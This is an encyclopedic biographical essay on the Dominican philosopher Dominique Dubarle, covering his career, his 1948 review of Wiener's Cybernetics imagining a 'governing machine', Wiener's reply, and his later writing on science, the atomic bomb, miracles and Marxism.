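# Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), Dominican philosopher of science and logic

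## Training, teaching and public roles

Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) was a French Dominican friar, philosopher and logician who taught in Paris and headed the philosophy faculty of the Institut Catholique there from 1967 to 1973. Outside his field he is known mainly for his December 1948 review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, in which he imagined a machine that would govern. Philosophers are more likely to know him for the book he wrote with André Doz, which puts part of Hegel's logic into algebraic form, and Catholic readers for his books on science and faith.

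The facts of his career come mostly from a handful of short notices. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, an author page from a Paris think tank on the future, covers his deanship and training in a single sentence. IxTheo's *Dubarle, Dominique 1907-1987*, a record in a German theological catalogue, gives his exact dates and birthplace. Its cataloguers drew on a Library of Congress file and an online encyclopedia, so its agreement with other entries is weak confirmation. The record also mistakenly places the Dominicans in the Dominican Republic. The *Revue philosophique de Louvain* printed the same dates of birth and death in 1987, so those two seem reliable, but the dates in between are a little less certain.

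### From Biviers to Le Saulchoir

Dubarle was born on 23 September 1907 in Biviers, a village in the Isère. He went to school in Paris at the Collège Stanislas, a Catholic school whose chaplain encouraged his vocation, and then joined the Dominicans, as did his younger brother André-Marie. The Dominicans, formally the Order of Preachers, are a Catholic religious order founded in the thirteenth century for preaching and study. Members put O.P. after their names. They are friars, who go where they are needed to preach or teach, whereas monks normally stay in one monastery.

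Dubarle became a priest in 1931 and took doctorates in philosophy and theology in 1933. The year he entered the order can only be guessed. Marie-Dominique Chenu, a historian of theology twelve years his senior, took a little under six years to go from the novitiate to ordination, from September 1913 to April 1919, according to *Vie et œuvre de Marie-Dominique Chenu*. At the same pace, Dubarle would have entered around 1925, more or less straight from school.

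He also taught at Le Saulchoir, the house of studies of the Dominicans' Paris province, though the years are uncertain. When the French state seized most of the order's convents in 1903, the province sent its novices and students to Kain, outside Tournai in Belgium. They moved into a former Cistercian convent named for a clump of willows (*saules*) at the edge of its park. The school later returned to France, to Étiolles near Paris, and kept the name. A reference to "Father Dubarle of Le Saulchoir" may therefore point to either country, and to either Dominique or his brother André-Marie, who also taught there.

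The house taught Thomism, the philosophy and theology based on the work of Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican. Rome had made Thomism nearly compulsory in the years before Dubarle's studies. In June 1914 Pope Pius X told Catholic schools of philosophy to teach Thomas's principles and main doctrines. A month later the Vatican office for higher studies published twenty-four theses summarizing Thomas's teaching, and it wanted every candidate for a doctorate in theology to accept them. Dominican professors at the Angelicum, the order's college in Rome, considered the theses binding on the whole Church, while the Jesuits at the Gregorian University took a looser view.

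Chenu, who studied at the Angelicum in those years, thought that his teachers had taken Thomas out of his historical context and turned him into a sacred metaphysics. He brought this criticism back to Le Saulchoir, where he directed studies through most of the 1930s. Neither Futuribles nor IxTheo names any of Dubarle's teachers. The dates would allow Dubarle to have been Chenu's disciple, but the fact that both men were at Le Saulchoir is weak evidence of influence. Chenu approached Thomas through history, whereas Dubarle's best-known work dealt with logic and the sciences.

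It is less clear where Dubarle learned mathematical logic, the study of proof and inference by means of symbols and exact rules, which was already a technical subject when he was a student. *Futuribles* describes him as trained in it and in the epistemology of science (the theory of how the sciences come to know things), but names no place or teacher. A Dominican course of the 1920s is unlikely to have covered it, and French universities offered very little before the war, so he may have taught himself much of it. By 1948 he was writing for specialists. That year he published an article in the *Revue de métaphysique et de morale* on the last philosophical work of Jean Cavaillès, a philosopher of mathematics whom the Germans had shot in 1944 for his part in the Resistance. Cavaillès wrote the book in prison, and it is difficult for readers who cannot already follow arguments about formal systems.

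### A chair in Paris, and the physicists

In 1944 Dubarle became professor of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris, a private Catholic institution founded in 1875 that stopped calling itself a university after an 1880 law reserved the word for state institutions. Little is known about his courses there. The best clue is an interview, *la bombe atomique n'est pas la pire menace !* ("the atomic bomb is not the worst threat"), in which the journalist André Parinaud introduces him as professor of the philosophy of science. The interview is undated, but 1962 or 1963 is a reasonable guess, because Dubarle mentions the years "between 1945 and 1962" and his book on civilisation and the atom, which Futuribles dates to 1962, was already out.

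The interview also helps to interpret an odd claim that Dubarle collaborated with the physicist Louis Leprince-Ringuet to solve problems in nuclear physics. Read literally, this would make him a working scientist.

Leprince-Ringuet was a serious experimentalist. The biographical note in the European University Institute's *Leprince-Ringuet, Louis* dates his thesis to 1936. It dealt with the way very energetic particles, some of them from cosmic rays, interact with matter. In the same year he became professor of physics at the École polytechnique, the state engineering school, and director of a nuclear physics laboratory. He joined the direction of France's atomic energy commission in 1951 and chaired the scientific committee of CERN, the European physics laboratory, from 1964. It is hard to see what a man with doctorates in philosophy and theology would have solved for such a laboratory,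 and Dubarle's known publications include no paper in physics. (IxTheo lists none, but a theological catalogue would not list one anyway, so that counts for little.)

Dubarle and Leprince-Ringuet also had other common ground. The European University Institute's note describes Leprince-Ringuet as inspired by Christian humanism. According to the obituary that the Collège de France (2024) has put online, he brought physics teaching at Polytechnique into the twentieth century. He cut back the old optics course to make room for wave mechanics, including the questions of whether a particle has a definite place (localisation) and whether its present state fixes its future (determinism). By 1946 he had added nuclear energy. A philosopher of science can discuss localisation and determinism with a physicist on fairly equal terms.

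Dubarle's own account of his dealings with scientists fits this milder version. He told Parinaud that he had sometimes taken part in meetings of the scientists who, from 1945, worried about their responsibility for the bomb. He had been in the United States during the reactions that led to what he called the trial of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, who lost his security clearance in 1954. He said he had also attended scientific gatherings such as the large international conferences of 1955 and 1958 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The mood there, he said, was "too euphoric", and people had to lower their hopes afterwards.

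Speaking of the months after the discovery in 1938 that uranium atoms split, Dubarle said *j'y ai assisté*, which can mean either that he was present or just that he lived through it. He added that people around Frédéric Joliot were already thinking about reactors and bombs in 1939. Joliot had won a Nobel prize with Irène Joliot-Curie, and Leprince-Ringuet took over his chair at the Collège de France in 1959. If Dubarle did have a connection to a laboratory before the war, the interview points to Joliot's circle more than to that of Leprince-Ringuet, whose name never comes up.

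The evidence suggests that physicists included Dubarle in their conversations, and he may well have discussed the meaning of the new physics with Leprince-Ringuet. It does not support a claim of joint research, since no co-signed paper or laboratory notebook has turned up.

In the same interview, Dubarle includes himself among the scientists when he speaks of what "we", as men of science, must do to grow up politically, and he is unsentimental about their progress. By his account, the leading scientists of 1945 hoped for a world government that included scientists. They then found that politicians saw scientists only as subordinates, and that the states paying for research expected military and political returns.

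Dubarle was more impressed by a series of semi-private meetings, now known as the Pugwash conferences, that began in Canada in 1957 with the backing of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. American and Soviet scientists discussed weapons there, and both governments soon sent observers or advisers. Dubarle called it a diplomacy in rubber gloves, because officials could try out the outline of a solution without dirtying their own hands. He describes the meetings in some detail but does not say that he attended any. He did not think the meetings gave scientists any authority. Scientists become "indispensable auxiliaries", he said, but do not hold power.

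### The Council, a broadcast and the deanship

By the 1960s Dubarle was also speaking to people well outside the Church. In 1964 he took part in the Week of Marxist Thought, a series of public debates organised by French Communist intellectuals, and published *Pour un dialogue avec le marxisme*.

Dubarle served as an expert at the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops in Rome. This may have been a modest role, since several hundred theologians served in the same capacity. They advised bishops, and some helped to draft texts, but they could not vote. Some were officially appointed by the pope and others came as one bishop's private adviser, and it is unclear which Dubarle was. Given his interests, he would have had most to offer on *Gaudium et spes*, the Council's document on the Church in the modern world, which deals with scientific culture and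 modern weapons. However, the biographical notices do not connect him with any commission or text, so the document is only a place to look for his contribution.

In 1965 the film-maker Éric Rohmer, then working for schools television, filmed Dubarle and the philosopher Brice Parain discussing Pascal's wager, the argument that it is reasonable to bet on God's existence. The twenty-two-minute programme is now available on the Criterion Channel as *On Pascal*. Laurent Thirouin (2020), in *Sous le signe de Pascal*, points out that Dubarle, the friar, was unexpectedly warier of Pascal than Parain was, and quotes Rohmer on the link between this film and his feature *My Night at Maud's* (1969).

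Dubarle became dean of the philosophy faculty at about sixty and held the post from 1967 to 1973. In a recollection on the website of the Institut Catholique de Paris, Father Philippe Capelle-Dumont, who was elected dean in 1994, says he had to prepare the faculty's centenary at UNESCO almost at once and also founded a book series on philosophy and theology. If the job was similar in 1967, it combined administration with a good deal of representing the faculty to the outside world. Little is recorded of Dubarle's own deanship, though it spanned the student revolt of May 1968 and its aftermath. Capelle-Dumont includes him on a short list of exceptional figures from the faculty's first century, alongside Jacques Maritain, the best-known French Thomist of the time. The list is part of a colleague's anniversary tribute, but the choice of Dubarle still carries some weight.

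After his deanship, Dubarle returned to the earliest part of his training. In 1981 he published a study of Augustine, about ninety pages long, in *Recherches augustiniennes*. Its subject was what he called "theologal ontology", an account of being that has God in view from the start. He extended the project in *Dieu avec l'être* (1986), a book of nearly four hundred pages that runs from the Greek philosopher Parmenides to Thomas Aquinas. He died on 25 April 1987, and the *Revue des études augustiniennes* published an obituary that year. His book on the ontology of Thomas Aquinas came out in 1996.

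## The 1948 review of Wiener's Cybernetics

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the name cybernetics, from the Greek word for steersman, to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His book *Cybernetics* came out on 22 October 1948, and Dubarle's review appeared on 28 December, on page 3 of *Le Monde* according to Futuribles. The headline referred to a new science and a move "towards the machine for governing".

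### How the book reached Dubarle

In the spring of 1947 Wiener came to France for a mathematics congress in Nancy. In Paris he met Enrique Freymann of the publishing house Hermann, who persuaded him to write a general account of his ideas, something he had always refused to do. According to Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, Wiener wrote the book that summer in Mexico, MIT's press tried to recover the rights, and the two publishers settled on a joint release in which Hermann kept the international market. Neither Wiener nor Freymann expected it to sell well, according to Johnson (2014), in *'French' Cybernetics*, yet it went through five reprints in six months. The joint release meant that the book was available in Paris as soon as it was in Boston, but only in English, and the first French translation came out in 2014.

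It is less clear how Dubarle came to review the book. An editor may have approached him, or he may have offered the piece himself, but nobody seems to have recorded which. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to digital technology, reprinted the article in *Règne machinal* (2021) with a preface that calls him the newspaper's science columnist. The preface gives no evidence, and Triclot, who devoted a study to the article, describes him only as a theologian with a passion for logic. The byline was simply "P. Dubarle", where the P. presumably stands for *Père*. He was well suited to the task, since Wiener had mixed hard mathematics with philosophy and Dubarle was at home in both.

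Dubarle probably had a second source. Triclot infers this from the machines Dubarle lists. A reading device for the blind, an anti-aircraft predictor and a chess player all come from *Cybernetics*, but the machines for library searches and office work match those in an article by Louis Couffignal, the pioneer of French calculating machines. The article appeared in the popular science magazine *Atomes* in February 1948, a few months after the physicist Léon Brillouin and the mathematician Joseph Pérès had written there about "electronic brains". The inference is reasonable, but Dubarle names no work other than Wiener's.

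### From calculation to government

Dubarle began with the size and speed of the American computers. They took up more than a hundred square metres. One could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, before the shell landed, while a skilled person needed two days. He thought the computers' arrival probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

This was because Dubarle saw the calculators as one kind of machine in a larger group, which included a machine to turn print into sound for blind people, one to search the world's libraries on any question, anti-aircraft predictors, machines that might run a postal-cheque office or eventually a bank, and a chess-playing machine. All of them collect data and work methodically on a set problem until they reach a solution, which they carry out if necessary. He described them as machines for gathering and processing information, whose results could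 be decisions as well as knowledge. The rest of his argument depends on this step. An anti-aircraft predictor, for example, helps to direct the gun instead of leaving somebody else to decide what to do with the answer, as a calculator does.

He also followed Wiener in comparing computers with the nervous system. A nerve ending either fires or does not, like a circuit that transmits a pulse for 1 and nothing for 0, and synapses combine signals much as relays do. Dubarle extended the comparison to illness. A flaw in the programme could send a machine into a kind of madness, in which it kept doing absurd work until someone corrected it. Oddly, when he turned to politics, his fears concerned a governing machine that worked, and he did not discuss what would happen if a state relied on one that malfunctioned in this way.

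Dubarle's political argument starts from economics and public opinion, where behaviour seems to show some statistical regularity. He imagined a machine that would gather information, for instance on production and markets, and work out how the situation was most likely to develop, given people's average psychology and the measures available at that moment. He then extended the idea to a state apparatus covering the whole system of political decisions, either in a world of many states or under a single world government. This *machine à gouverner* might make up, "for good or ill, who knows", for the obvious shortcomings of politicians and their usual institutions.

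Dubarle anticipated the objection that people are less predictable than numbers. Human affairs allow only probable values, he wrote, so the machine would have to work with probabilities, which the computers of 1948 did not do. But the anti-aircraft predictor already used the type of aircraft and its course so far to estimate the most likely position of a pilot who knew he was under fire. He took this as proof that forecasting was possible in theory, and the chess machine as proof that a machine could also find the most favourable decision, within certain limits.

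Dubarle combined the two with John von Neumann's theory of games, a mathematical treatment of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He argued that government resembles such a game, except that its rules are incomplete and it has many leading players and a great deal of data. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every area and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. It could then force any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without any violence from outside the game. For example (not one Dubarle gave), a manufacturer who defies the plan might find that the state has foreseen this and already arranged credit and supplies so that he fails. Dubarle added that lovers of *le meilleur des mondes*, the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, had something to dream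 about.

### Chess, polls and the limits of forecasting

The review probably rests too much on the example of chess. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Even so, Dubarle claimed only that a machine could beat an average player, never miss a mate in three, and foil plans that depended on seeing four or five moves ahead. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) claimed even less for his own design. It would examine every possibility for two moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions by some rough method, because the number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to play out a whole game.

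Politics has almost none of the features that make chess tractable. Von Neumann's best-known result shows that when two players have directly opposed interests, each has a strategy, sometimes a random mix of moves, that secures a certain average result whatever the other does. With many players, who can form and break alliances, the theory no longer gives a single best strategy in this way. Dubarle admitted that there would be many players, but he did not say how much of the mathematics would still apply. He also never said what the governing machine would try to maximise, which is obvious in chess but is the subject of most political argument. Good forecasts alone would not force anyone to cooperate, so the state in his example must already control things that others cannot do without.

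The anti-aircraft predictor is a better analogy in one respect, since the pilot is trying to escape. But an aircraft can turn only so fast, and the forecast has to hold only while the shell is in the air. A forecast about an economy has to hold for months or years, and people can read it and change their plans.

Dubarle wrote that the machine was "perhaps fortunately" not for the very near future, partly because of the volume of information to collect and process quickly, but mainly because forecasts of human behaviour are unstable. The rules of the human game change during play, sometimes very fast, with the situations the game produces and the players' psychological reactions to each result. He thought this might make the mechanical handling of human affairs not just complicated but completely fruitless. Wiener had expressed a related doubt in *Cybernetics*. He thought social statistics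 cover periods too short to be much use, since it makes little sense to lump together the economics of steel before and after the Bessemer process transformed the industry.

Dubarle offered the Gallup poll as an example, which had just wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the 1948 American presidential election. The example is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because a poll can fail through a poor sample or because the pollsters stopped asking too early, and neither would show that voters had changed the rules. Dubarle said only that it "seems" a fairly good example.

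He then asked what could make the game stable enough for the machine to work, and found only two conditions. Under the first, most players are so unaware of what is going on that informed players can exploit them and even organise ways to paralyse their awareness. Under the second, people are sufficiently willing to leave matters to one or a few leaders, who enjoy arbitrary privileges for the sake of stability. Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gave no proof, and it is unclear what theorem he had in mind. He did not consider that laws and settled customs also keep rules steady. The reasoning still has some force without the mathematics, because if forecasts fail when people notice and respond to them, a government that wants reliable forecasts has a motive to stop people noticing.

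Dubarle concluded that the century was hesitating between endless turbulence and a political Leviathan. He called the Leviathan of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century theorist of absolute sovereignty, only a pleasant joke by comparison. He saw a risk of a vast world city in which deliberate injustice would be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness of the masses". As a modest practical step, he suggested that the teams creating cybernetics might do well to add a few serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher interested in the subject. He did not say what they would do or what power they would have to stop anything.

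Readers have disagreed about the article's tone. Triclot reads it as a radical dystopia and speaks of deep distrust. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, compares it with the philosopher Cynthia Fleury's 2014 complaint that probability governs decisions, and finds Dubarle less alarmist. Moatti focuses on the middle of the text, where Dubarle explains probabilistic reasoning calmly, while Triclot gives more weight to the end. Dubarle's warning is firmer than his forecast, which is conditional and undated, because a government could keep people unaware, or persuade them to submit, long before anyone had built the whole machine.

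### What Dubarle missed about computers

Triclot admires Dubarle's phrase about gathering and processing information, which he considers astonishingly early. Hardly any computers in the modern sense existed when Dubarle wrote, and certainly none in France, though a prototype had run at Manchester in June 1948. But Triclot thinks Dubarle missed the decisive idea, the universal machine with a stored program. A universal machine can do the work of any other information-processing machine if given the right instructions, and storing those instructions in its memory makes it easy to switch jobs. Dubarle's chess player, bank clerk and librarian would then be three programs for the same computer. He presented them as separate kinds of machine and came near the idea only in a parenthesis, where he said that a computer could change its own wiring during a calculation as its program directed.

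The criticism is correct, although Triclot concedes that historians have drawn the break between calculators and computers largely in hindsight. Around 1950 engineers were building all sorts of hybrids. The omission barely weakens the political argument, because a governing machine made of fifty special devices would raise the same problems of data and changing rules as one universal computer. But it did leave Dubarle without a reason to expect such machines to spread quickly and cheaply.

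Triclot argues more broadly that this dystopia helped to define the computer in France. Dubarle explained the new machines by imagining their future use in administration, a choice that fitted French engineering. Couffignal had visited the American projects and returned convinced that their approach was wrong. He planned a machine that would work like a calculating office, carrying out several parts of a job at once, and he regarded its design as a problem in the scientific organisation of work. The machine had no large memory, stored program or conditional branching (the ability to choose the next step based on a result), and the project failed in 1952.

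The resemblance is real, but it is better evidence of Couffignal's influence on Dubarle than of Dubarle's own influence, because Couffignal had published his ideas ten months before the review. The article could have shaped the French idea of the computer only if engineers or managers took something from it, and Triclot does not identify any who did. He does show that Dubarle moved in the same circles as such people in the following years, which makes some influence plausible.

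### Wiener's reply

Wiener called the review "very penetrating" and quoted about half a dozen paragraphs of it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), his book for general readers. In the revised text, they come straight after his discussion of chess machines. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations, and Wiener considered this an imminent danger.

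The translation is loose, which matters because many English-speaking readers know Dubarle only through it. Dubarle's machine takes account of the measures that a government can take, but Wiener's version changes these to quantities that someone can measure, so the machine seems to observe society without trying out policies. Dubarle contrasted probabilistic reasoning with the deterministic reasoning of existing computers, but readers of the English could easily take those computers as examples of probabilistic reasoning. The allusion to Huxley is also lost, because *le meilleur des mondes* becomes "the best of worlds".

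Wiener answered that the danger was that a person or group might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. The machines were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. Political leaders might also do without the machines and govern through techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought people were protected for the time being because the machine could not take account of the enormous range of human possibilities. It could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had practically disappeared.

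This corrects Dubarle less than it seems to, because he had not predicted a machine with a will of its own. His machine serves a state, and his first condition for stability is that informed players exploit the rest. Wiener's point about differences between individuals is also close to Dubarle's about unstable forecasts. Judging by the printed evidence, the two men mostly agreed, although *La pluralité des rapports à la technique et la science politique plurielle*, a paper on technology and political science, presents their exchange as a debate over the vision of man.

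Wiener did go further in treating the danger as already present. He believed that government agencies were applying game theory to war, economic conflict and propaganda, and that the Russians had refined it by allowing for their opponents' psychological limits, especially fatigue. In his view, a sort of *machine à gouverner* was therefore already operating on both sides of the Cold War, though as a mechanical way of making policy and not as a single device. His evidence about the Russians was thin. He said it lay more in deeds than in words, and he gave no particulars.

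Wiener also gave the philosopher Dubarle had requested a job, which the request itself had not done. He wrote that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He considered bureaus, armies and corporations that use people as cogs to be machines too, and thought none of them would give the right answers to the wrong questions. The chess analogy had left out the choice of purposes, because the rules of chess already set the purpose of the game.

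### Among the French cyberneticians

Dubarle soon joined the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, perhaps as a result of the review. The young engineer Robert Vallée started this learned society with Wiener and the physicist Louis de Broglie as patrons. Triclot dates its creation to 1950, but Johnson gives 1949, as does the title of the chapter *Le Cercle d'études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018) in a history of French cybernetics. Johnson counts fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. Other members included Couffignal and Georges Guilbaud, the mathematician who introduced game theory to France.

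In September 1950 the Catholic-inspired review *Esprit* published a group of essays on thinking machines, including contributions from Dubarle, Guilbaud and the physician Paul Chauchard. *Ecos culturales de Europa*, a column in the Chilean review *Atenea*, cited the group as a sign of the interest in the subject. Albert Béguin, who had just become editor of *Esprit*, opened the group by attacking technocrats, people who claim to run society by efficiency and statistics alone. He warned of a Kafkaesque world whose only joy would be that everything worked well. According to Triclot, Béguin was drawing on Dubarle's 1948 article.

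Dubarle's own essay was much more restrained. He observed that various books and articles had led educated readers to think that science was about to master human affairs and make government rational. He did not mention his own piece in *Le Monde*, an obvious example. He now wrote that the resources for scientifically effective government had "almost not begun to exist", and that there was time to think about it. Triclot sees a retreat here, in which Dubarle left the political criticism to Béguin and concentrated on what mathematics could do with human facts. That describes the change in tone fairly. But although Dubarle no longer invoked the Leviathan, the substance of his view had changed less, because he had already said in 1948 that people could not seriously hope to master stable forecasts of human behaviour.

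He stayed involved with the mathematics for at least another decade. In the early 1960s he attended Guilbaud's seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems at the École pratique des hautes études, a research school in Paris. He also sat on the terminology commission of the French society for operational research, the use of mathematics to plan and run organisations. He had earlier imagined the state as the best-informed player in a game, and he was now helping to settle the vocabulary of people who advised planners. This was consistent with his 1948 request for a philosopher among the technicians, a role he seems to have taken on himself.

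The journal *Culture Technique* reprinted the 1948 article in 1990, and Futuribles later reused it as a "future of yesteryear". Riviere (2010) quoted it in *Allende, la informática y la revolución*, a piece on computing and revolution in Allende's Chile in the Spanish edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*. Pièces et main d'œuvre set it beside a 1980 article from *Le Monde* on computerised files and linked both directly to the digital passes that people in France had to show in public places in 2021. The comparison works for surveillance but not very well for Dubarle's machine, because a pass can control entry without forecasting what anyone will do next.

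## Science, technical power and Christian thought

Dubarle returned to cybernetics in three of the five chapters of *Humanisme scientifique et raison chrétienne* (1953), a collection of essays and lectures on science and faith. Reginald Trevett's English translation, *Scientific Humanism and Christian Thought*, came out in New York in 1956, and the American Catholic journal *New Scholasticism* reviewed it in 1957.

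### What a Christian can accept in scientific humanism

Scientific humanism is the belief that scientific knowledge and methods are humanity's best means of improving itself, and perhaps the source of its ideals. Julian Huxley, the biologist who first headed UNESCO, proposed something like it in 1946 as the organisation's philosophy.

Dubarle accepted a good deal of this. He traced modern science to "a great and almost painful insistence on the integrity of thought" in front of things. Research therefore begins in a kind of honesty, which a Christian has no reason to resent. He also accepted that philosophy should give up some of its old subject matter. In the synthesis that Thomism inherited from Aristotle, the study of nature was part of philosophy, and Dubarle thought the boundary between them was ambiguous. Philosophy had been the matrix of the sciences, he wrote, but they had to go their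 own way, and by doing so they would free and purify philosophy in return. Philosophers could then presumably concentrate on questions outside physics.

Dubarle rejected the idea that scientific progress is enough. In a short notice, *Humanisme Scientifique Et Raison Chretienne* (1954), the reviewer I.T. took this to be the book's main argument, but thought its most original claim was that science can be as sinful as anything else people do. This claim fits Dubarle's praise of science rather well, because if research depends on a moral quality in the researcher, it can also go wrong morally, and good results do not excuse it.

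Michael Hoskin, reviewing *Scientific Humanism and Christian Thought* for the English Dominicans' journal *Blackfriars*, admired the second chapter but found the book as a whole so general that it read as "vagueness and prolixity". He also noted that Dubarle cited Wiener's *Cybernetics* once under its short title and French publisher, and nine pages later under its full title and American publisher, misspelt. Dubarle had apologised in his preface for the repetitions and lack of cohesion, but this does not answer the complaint about generality. I.T. described the generality more kindly, as delicate allusion and cautious suggestion.

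Huxley would have agreed with Dubarle that people need ideals as well as techniques. They disagree over whether those ideals have to be Christian, and general remarks about the limits of progress cannot settle that question. Hoskin's objection matters most here, because this is where Dubarle needs an argument.

### The bomb and the duty to refuse

In 1958 Pax Christi France, the French branch of a Catholic peace movement, published *L'Atome pour ou contre l'homme*, a book of more than 350 pages on atomic energy. Leprince-Ringuet wrote the preface and Dubarle the introduction. This is much better evidence of a connection between the two men than the claim that they did research together.

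Dubarle's own book on the subject was *La civilisation et l'atome* (1962). Some lists date both this book and *Humanisme scientifique* to 1964, but the library record gives 1962 for this one, and I.T. had reviewed *Humanisme scientifique* ten years before that date. In his interview with Parinaud, Dubarle explained why he thought the bomb had changed the position of scientists.

In Dubarle's account, scientists before the war produced knowledge and left engineers and industrialists to apply it. The benefits were large and the drawbacks small, so scientists could see themselves as liberators. With the bomb, scientists did the technical work themselves, and the first visible result was some 200,000 deaths. He said that people at Los Alamos shouted for joy in the corridors at the news of Hiroshima and grasped only later what it meant. He did not hold all scientists equally responsible. He thought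 nobody could expect a laboratory technician or a schoolteacher to be as aware of these problems as a Nobel laureate might be, and that some laureates cared mainly about their technique.

Parinaud suggested that a brotherhood of scientists strong enough to counterbalance governments was utopian. Dubarle agreed, and added that a single world government would be a mistake even in a reasonably developed and equal world. He argued that each nation invents itself through its own history, as the new states of Asia and Africa had just shown. He compared peoples to vines, which differ between Bordeaux and Burgundy. He wanted politics to remain national, while all continents would share social aims such as better living standards and technical education. This division is harder to maintain than he suggested, since common aims cost money and national governments control taxes and trade.

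He still expected scientists to refuse to do certain things. At some point, he thought, people would have to declare that they would never do them again, and let no prayer, persuasion or violence move them. He compared this to a routed army in which one man stops fleeing, then stops another, until the line holds. Aristotle used this image in the *Posterior Analytics* to explain how the mind forms a general idea from many perceptions, though Dubarle believed it was about human affairs.

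Dubarle thought scientists were especially well placed to stop the rout, but he did not say which acts they should refuse. His own account of their position also weakens his view, because a government that pays for research and treats scientists as subordinates can often replace a physicist who refuses. The first scientist to refuse needs some reason to think that others will refuse too.

Dubarle could imagine worse things than atomic war. The world had three billion people, and he expected six billion in fifty years, about four billion of them without enough to eat. The gap between rich and poor regions would double, and people would be more aware of it, so "anything can happen". His population forecast proved too low and his hunger forecast too high. By 2012 the world had about seven billion people, and the United Nations counted fewer than one billion as undernourished, though Dubarle's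 category of people who do not eat their fill is broader than the official measure. His fear of visible inequality does not depend on the exact numbers, but it is much less dramatic without mass hunger.

Dubarle also worried about biology. Researchers were producing the first precise maps of proteins with 15,000 atoms or more. Soon, he said, they might make almost living organisms in the laboratory, steer evolution, and learn enough about the links between mind and body to act on individuals or whole masses of people. The last possibility recalls the governing machine of 1948, with biological means in place of forecasts. *L'éthique du complexe scientifico-technique selon Dominique Dubarle* (2017), a twenty-four-page article in a French journal of moral theology, discusses this side of his work.

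### Science without proofs of faith

In *Approches d'une théologie de la science* (1967), Dubarle began with a person formed by both the sciences and Christianity, and asked how that person could live and think honestly with both. Christian writers have often instead used science to defend the faith. Pope Pius XII came close to this in 1951, when he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that modern cosmology seemed to bear witness to the moment of creation.

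The Polish priest Maciej Bała (2000), in *Nauka i wiara*, discusses how Dubarle applied this to miracles, mystery and evolution, where many people expect science and faith to collide. (Bała calls him a physicist as well as a philosopher, which is too generous.)

Dubarle's first rule for scientists was to be surprised at nothing. If told of a miracle, they should answer that they will observe it, that it is as interesting as any other fact but no more so, and that they will decide later what to do with the data. In his view, they would exceed their competence if they declared that a miracle had happened. An undiscovered law might explain the event, and researchers can never measure it as fully as they would like. Science also looks for events that recur under known conditions, whereas a miracle is by definition a single exception.

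According to Dubarle, they can still show that the event does not fit what anyone knows about nature so far and say, as far as they are able, that there is no reason to expect this to change. Both findings are negative. The Catholic procedure at Lourdes works in much the same way (the example is not Dubarle's). Doctors say only that they cannot explain a cure, and a bishop decides whether to call it a miracle.

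Dubarle called judging such a case an act of *expertise*, like a specialist's decision on whether a doubtful painting is genuine. He held that it involves the whole person, possibly including the person's faith, and normally goes beyond applying a technique. Bała objects that Dubarle never says what this act consists of. Bała thinks an expert has simply learned, through long experience, to apply general rules to particular cases.

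Bała is right that the idea needs more explanation. Dubarle could reply that experts often recognise a forgery before they can state a rule that it breaks. But an art expert's judgement can be checked against pigments and documents, and nothing comparable exists for a miracle. The prediction that an event will remain unexplained is also hard to reconcile with Dubarle's own warning about undiscovered laws. A cautious scientist would probably say only that nobody can explain the event today.

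Dubarle objected to the catechism's definition of mystery as a truth that people must believe though reason can neither discover nor understand it. Under that definition, he argued, science and mystery would separate in the soul like oil and water in a jug, however hard anyone shook them. He returned to the ancient meaning of mystery as something that nobody can pass on to the uninitiated. In his view, love and choice count for more here than information. Christians cross a threshold and come to share in God's life, and from then on the mystery is evident to them even though the intellect does not grasp all of it.

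Dubarle thought working scientists would understand the believer's longing for God fairly easily, because they too want to reach beyond what they know. He was more worried about people who trust science without practising it. He thought progress had removed the things in daily life that once turned their thoughts towards the infinite, and he warned that a faith with no roots in the culture of its time would sooner or later disappear. A chemist's curiosity about a protein does resemble a believer's longing in some ways, but it gives the chemist no reason to think that God exists.

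Dubarle considered evolution an essential part of the scientific picture of the world. He thought it challenged philosophers' accounts of life before it touched the doctrine of creation, and that any philosophy that took it seriously would move towards some of Hegel's views. As Bała notes, Dubarle did not define evolution, so it is unclear how much of this concerns Darwin's theory and how much a general idea of nature as development.

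### In debate with the Marxists

Dubarle had already tried his method on people who accepted science but not Christianity when he lectured in Paris and Lyon in the winter of 1964, at the Communists' Weeks of Marxist Thought. He built *Pour un dialogue avec le marxisme* around the two lectures and included long extracts from a Soviet report by the party ideologist Leonid Ilyichev, who maintained that every advance of science pushes religion back and that communism required religion to disappear completely.

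Teófilo Urdánoz, a fellow Dominican, gave the fullest account of the book in *En torno al dialogo con el marxismo* and objected to nearly all of it. By his summary, Dubarle told the Marxists that he accepted the materialism of science, that nobody should look for spiritual causes behind physical processes, and that neither God nor the soul was needed as an extra cause to explain how life or the human body appeared. This position greatly weakens Ilyichev's argument, because a biological explanation of life's origin does not undermine the faith of a believer who never used God to explain it.

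Urdánoz admitted that one could read this as a rule of method, under which scientists look for physical causes and leave other questions open, but he denied that Dubarle meant it that way. He accused Dubarle of treating the scientific explanation as sufficient and of drifting towards pantheism like Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who saw evolution as converging on Christ. Most of what Urdánoz reports, however, fits the reading as a rule of method. Dubarle maintained, for instance, that scientific materialism left room for philosophy and for a spiritual life "stronger than death".

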